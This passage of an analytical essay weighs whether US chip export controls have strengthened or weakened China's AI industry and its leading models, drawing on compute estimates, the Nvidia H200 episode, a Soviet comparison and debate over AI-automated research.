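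But laboratories have other reasons to publish, and the Chinese government was already encouraging open innovation in 2015. Graylin attributes China's open models to commercial competition rather than a state plan. He says Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Meta published its Llama models even though it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. The controls may have made openness more attractive, but Chinese laboratories would probably have published many of these models without them. American companies can use the published methods too, and Graylin even says this turns Chinese laboratories into "subsidiary development arms" for American ones.

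### A policy that began before the controls

Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) points out that China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chip self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015. An industry analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, puts Chinese government support for semiconductors at well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030.

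These dates show that the effort began before the October 2022 rules, but the rules could still have sped it up. Before 2022 the state was paying for Chinese chips, but China's internet companies mostly preferred to buy Nvidia's. The controls gave those companies their own reason to want a domestic supplier. Some signs since then point to a faster effort. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, although total investment in chips fell slightly. Some of that spending may have been stockpiling, since Chinese factories had learned to buy machines before the next rule came out.

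FDD also argues that the forced switch leaves Chinese AI companies with weaker chips and therefore higher costs. The policy at first strengthens Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which gain customers, while weakening the laboratories and cloud companies that depend on their chips. Whether the wider AI industry eventually gains depends on how fast those chips improve.

A protected market can also make a supplier lazy, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere. That risk is smaller in China than it would be with a single national supplier, since Huawei competes with Cambricon and several other firms. Huawei's output is currently limited by a shortage of memory rather than a lack of customers, so more guaranteed orders add few chips this year. They do give Huawei money for future factories and more feedback on its software.

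### Nvidia chips that Beijing kept out

Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips are a rare test of these arguments because Washington relaxed its restrictions and Beijing then imposed its own. In August 2025, after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese officials and state media warned companies against relying on American chips. Washington then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

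Only a small share of the H200s reached the mainland. By August 2026 Beijing was approving imports case by case, but it required each company to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November. About 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

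The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and much less for the quarter before. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back chips with about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why.

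This episode weakens Huang's argument. If American controls protected Huawei's market, that protection should have weakened once Washington approved the sales, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. FDD had predicted in September 2025 that Beijing would not let its companies become dependent on American chips again, whatever Washington allowed. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely "isn't realistic".

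Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing became this cautious because of them. Beijing did not stop Chinese companies from buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in the year after the 2022 rules. Washington has changed its policy repeatedly since then, so Beijing has good reason to fear another cut-off even when the chips are on offer. The H200 episode therefore shows that lifting the controls now would not quickly restore Nvidia's position, but not whether Beijing would have protected Huawei as firmly if the controls had never existed.

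The restrictions also hurt Chinese AI companies, which still wanted the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese university's procurement record listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. A seller's quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times the price of a year earlier. Chinese chips were evidently not yet good or plentiful enough to replace the H200 for these buyers. Graylin, who opposes broad chip controls, acknowledges that China is slowing its own laboratories by limiting what they can buy. Chinese officials seem willing to accept slower AI development for now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

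Requiring companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland could have made that choice easier, because Huawei would have kept its home market while Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's chips elsewhere. Nvidia's halt in shipments and the November rule on foreign data centres make this harder. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips, because companies that had planned to run their models on H200s will have to change their plans.

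### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union also tried to build a computer industry under Western export controls. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s Soviet planners gave up many of their own computer designs and decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

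Soviet chipmakers had guaranteed customers, as Huawei does now, but they never caught up. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller attributes much of this to weaknesses in the Soviet system. The industry copied foreign chips, which kept it a step behind, and it sold mainly to the military, so it had no large consumer market to pay for better production. It also lacked the network of foreign suppliers that American firms could use. In his account, the controls worsened these existing weaknesses. Chatham House accepts that Cold War controls on early semiconductors supported the idea of a chokepoint, but says this was because computing power then depended almost entirely on hardware.

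The Soviet case shows that a protected market alone does not create a strong chip industry, but it is a poor guide to China's prospects. Chinese chip firms compete with one another and sell to hundreds of millions of consumers. They bought foreign machines for decades before the controls and can still buy many older types. Chinese researchers also publish widely and read others' work. However, making the most advanced chips now takes machines far more complicated than anything the Soviet Union had to copy, and SMIC still has no EUV machine.

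### When Chinese chips would make up the loss

The controls increase China's total compute only if they add more computing power in Chinese chips than they keep out in foreign ones. A rough calculation suggests that they fall far short. Suppose that, without controls, Chinese companies would spend $50 billion a year, the figure Huang mentioned, on Nvidia's B300s. At $40,000 each, that would buy 1.25 million chips, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if the controls were responsible for all 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, those chips would replace less than a third of the lost computing power.

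The compute China loses to the controls each year would also grow. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, the same $50 billion would buy about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 12 million in 2030. Epoch projects that Chinese memory alone would support just under a million in 2028. In its optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million, enough to match the yearly loss. But some of those chips would exist without the controls, because China's plans predate them. If the controls accounted for half, the gain would be 6 to 9 million, still less than the 12 million lost.

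The result depends heavily on what Beijing would have allowed. If Beijing would have kept out most Nvidia chips anyway, the controls hurt China much less than this calculation suggests, but they also did less to create Huawei's market, because Beijing would have protected that market without them. Critics therefore contradict themselves if they argue both that the controls gave Huawei its customers and that Beijing would have shut Nvidia out anyway.

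The controls are most likely to backfire if the United States blocks Nvidia's chips while allied suppliers keep selling China the machines and memory to make its own, because Huawei would then have both guaranteed customers and the means to supply them. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that access to manufacturing equipment is the main constraint on China's AI chip production, and that tightening the equipment controls matters most.

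## Whether a smaller industry ends up with weaker leading models

If one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips, controls might limit the wider AI industry but have little effect on China's best models. But developing a leading model takes far more compute than the final training run alone, and much of that additional compute could otherwise serve users. If AI systems take over AI research, the number of these systems a country can run may determine how fast its methods improve.

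### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Laboratories spend most of their research compute on work that never becomes a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models. The spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, come from documents they published before listing their shares.

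| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and unreleased models. MiniMax's share depends on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them.

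Suppose a leader has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A follower with only 10 units could match those final runs only if it ran no experiments of its own, so it would have to know beforehand which design, data and settings work.

OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That year it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Half of the year-end total is 870,000, nearly a third of what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies together can use.

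Some of this research is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them, and chips work less efficiently at this than in ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in ordinary training and considerably less in reinforcement learning. The H20 is weak at ordinary training, but its fast memory helps a model write, so it can still help to build a leading model. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in The Wire China that Washington should restrict the H20 because running models had become part of improving them.

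A Chinese company could protect its research by serving fewer users, though it would lose what those users pay. By the rough estimate given earlier, serving all Chinese users for a day may take as much compute as the main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Turning away a tenth of them for ten days could then free enough compute for another such run, if the company doing the training had the chips.

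### Whether users pay for the next cluster

Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its share listing. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). That is more than eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can afford it only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

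Investors can fund a laboratory's losses for a while. In 2025, Anthropic lost a little over one dollar for each dollar of revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax were each losing more than ten dollars per dollar of revenue when they listed their shares in January 2026, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). Their share prices have risen, but they still have far less revenue to show investors than Anthropic does.

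Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI with money from their other businesses, so they don't need many AI customers to afford a computing cluster. The number of AI customers therefore matters most for leading models built by start-ups.

Users also supply information. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that people doing serious work with American models generate a record of failures, which helps developers train better models and attract more such users. The article gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible for coding agents, where a failed test shows what went wrong. A Chinese laboratory may never see those failures if its open-weight model runs on another company's servers.

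### If AI systems do the research

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how fast software improves:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute, its methods improve 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, as fast. If AI systems do all the research in both places, the follower can run only a tenth as many of them. It then has a tenth of the leader's research labor as well as a tenth of the compute, so its methods improve only 10% as fast.

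If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and both sides' training runs grow fourfold, as assumed earlier for the lag formula, the measured lag would grow by about four months a year with humans doing the research and six with AI doing it. Both figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Since 2023 the lag has held steady or shrunk, so Chinese laboratories must have learned a good deal from others or had a smaller shortage than this example assumes.

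The follower could use a larger share of its chips to run AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading laboratory with automated research will use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run these AI researchers, and 35% for their experiments. A follower with a tenth as much compute would have to use at least half of it to run the same number of AI researchers, which would leave few chips to test their ideas.

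#### Three arguments that compute decides the race

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, emphasizes this shortage of experiments. In its *Why America Wins*, AI systems enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because the researchers have to wait for compute. The group concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in human talent would barely matter. That conclusion is too strong, because if the benefit of extra talent falls off at a steady rate, four times the talent would still nearly double the speed of research. But this advantage would fade as AI systems took over the work.

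Although the Project emphasized compute, it expected China to trail by only three to six months through 2028. It assumed that in 2026 China would start pooling chips worth 10% of the world's compute in a single national effort, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. By late 2026 at least six Chinese companies were still training their own large models, so the pooling had hardly begun. The Project expected later outcomes to depend on enforcement. A slight American lead in 2027 would shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement were weak, while strong enforcement would produce a large lead lasting to 2035 and beyond.

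CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that China's national total of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one laboratory. Harithas thought China could already assemble 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American cluster at the time, and might later match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. He expected this to fail once a single model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030, because China's smuggled, export-compliant and domestic chips combined would no longer be enough. Slowing the wider industry would then also slow the best models, even without automated research, because training runs had grown. The 2026 evidence does not clearly point that way, since training most of that year's Claude models did not take millions of chips.

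Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods, and AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and China's evasion of the chip controls.

Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors. It also has to persuade investors, and Mowshowitz reads its filing as a business plan built on AI that improves itself. Its emphasis has also changed. In May Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute, while in December Kaplan, its chief science officer, mainly credited better algorithms. Both statements can be true if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most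 important resource" for AI research.

#### The evidence from late 2026

Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI speeds up its research. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from The News International, reported that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to help build its successors.

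AI may have helped with many tasks without yet shortening the whole process, because the slowest step limits the overall speed. Google also has a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about new products. The October finding deserves more weight because it was specifically about the pace of research, and a company can release models more often without making faster progress.

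Anthropic seems to have sped up more. It was developing AI around twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to a METR assessment reported by AP (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. By the formula above, doubling research compute makes progress 1.37 times as fast and quadrupling it makes progress 1.87 times as fast, which would explain almost all of the acceleration. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, though Anthropic's research compute may have grown more slowly.

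A chip shortage would slow the follower's research whether AI or extra experiments caused the acceleration, because a laboratory needs chips to run both. The disagreement therefore has limited bearing on China's prospects. But METR studied only one company, and outsiders cannot check much of its evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where experts were also divided. Some expected fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool.

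### What a follower can copy

A follower can skip the failed experiments behind a published method, as Zhipu did when it borrowed from DeepSeek. An open-weight model reveals its design even if its developer explains little, and a finished product at least shows what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute.

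If copying let followers skip most of the research, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax did, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Zhipu still spent nearly 90% of its research compute on work other than final runs, so copying evidently did not remove its need for experiments.

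Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understands a new method on the day of its release may still need three months to train a model with it, and leaders can copy followers in return. Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has no stronger rival model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. These estimates rest on a few models and narrow tests, and the savings vary enormously between tests.

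Chinese laboratories can also use American models as automated researchers. When an engineer in Beijing uses an American model to write and debug training code, the model runs on American chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their research. As long as they can, the number of automated researchers available to them does not depend entirely on China's own chips, although their experiments still do. American companies could end this access by keeping their best models for internal use, and they would have more reason to do so as those models got better at research. Automated research could therefore widen the gap by leading American companies to withhold their models, as well as by favoring laboratories with more chips.

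For now, export controls seem able to shrink China's AI industry without also weakening its leading models, because Chinese laboratories can copy many of the discoveries they lack the resources to make themselves. That would change if AI systems did most of the research and their owners kept both the systems and the results private.

### What the lag should do next

If an industry's total compute helps improve its leading models, China's lag should keep growing even if the compute ratio stays the same. If copying makes up for the shortage, the lag should stay within roughly its present range, however short of chips China's cloud companies are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, provide a recent starting point for cyber security, an important skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was about as good at it as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

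A single jump in the lag would not be enough to show a feedback. The crackdown on distillation and the November rule on remote access could add a few months to the lag in 2027, but if they were the only cause, it should then level off. Continued growth in the lag in 2028 and 2029 would be better evidence, but only if Chinese training runs had grown as fast as American ones. If American runs had grown faster, the lag would lengthen even without a feedback.

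To tell whether a smaller industry ends up with weaker leading models, outsiders would need to know how much compute each laboratory has and how it is used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the company's own compute allocation and for how much of its research AI performs. Similar figures from other American laboratories and from Chinese ones would show whether China's lag grows fastest where AI does most of the research.

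Measuring the lag only in months could also mislead. If the best models gain 16 points a year on a capability index, a seven-month lag equals about nine points. If the rate of progress doubles in both countries and the lag stays at seven months, the gap grows to almost 19 points. Analysts should track the gap in both months and points, because a steady lag in months could hide a growing difference in what the models can do.

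American laboratories might slow down on purpose. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures. If American companies waited at such a limit and Chinese companies did not, China's lag would shrink even if the controls were working.

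European labs are a useful comparison because they can buy any chip but have much less money than the American leaders. If Mistral and the Chinese labs fall behind at a similar pace, the most likely explanation is a shortage of compute, whatever its cause. If only the Chinese labs fall behind, the controls and the loss of access to American models are more likely causes.
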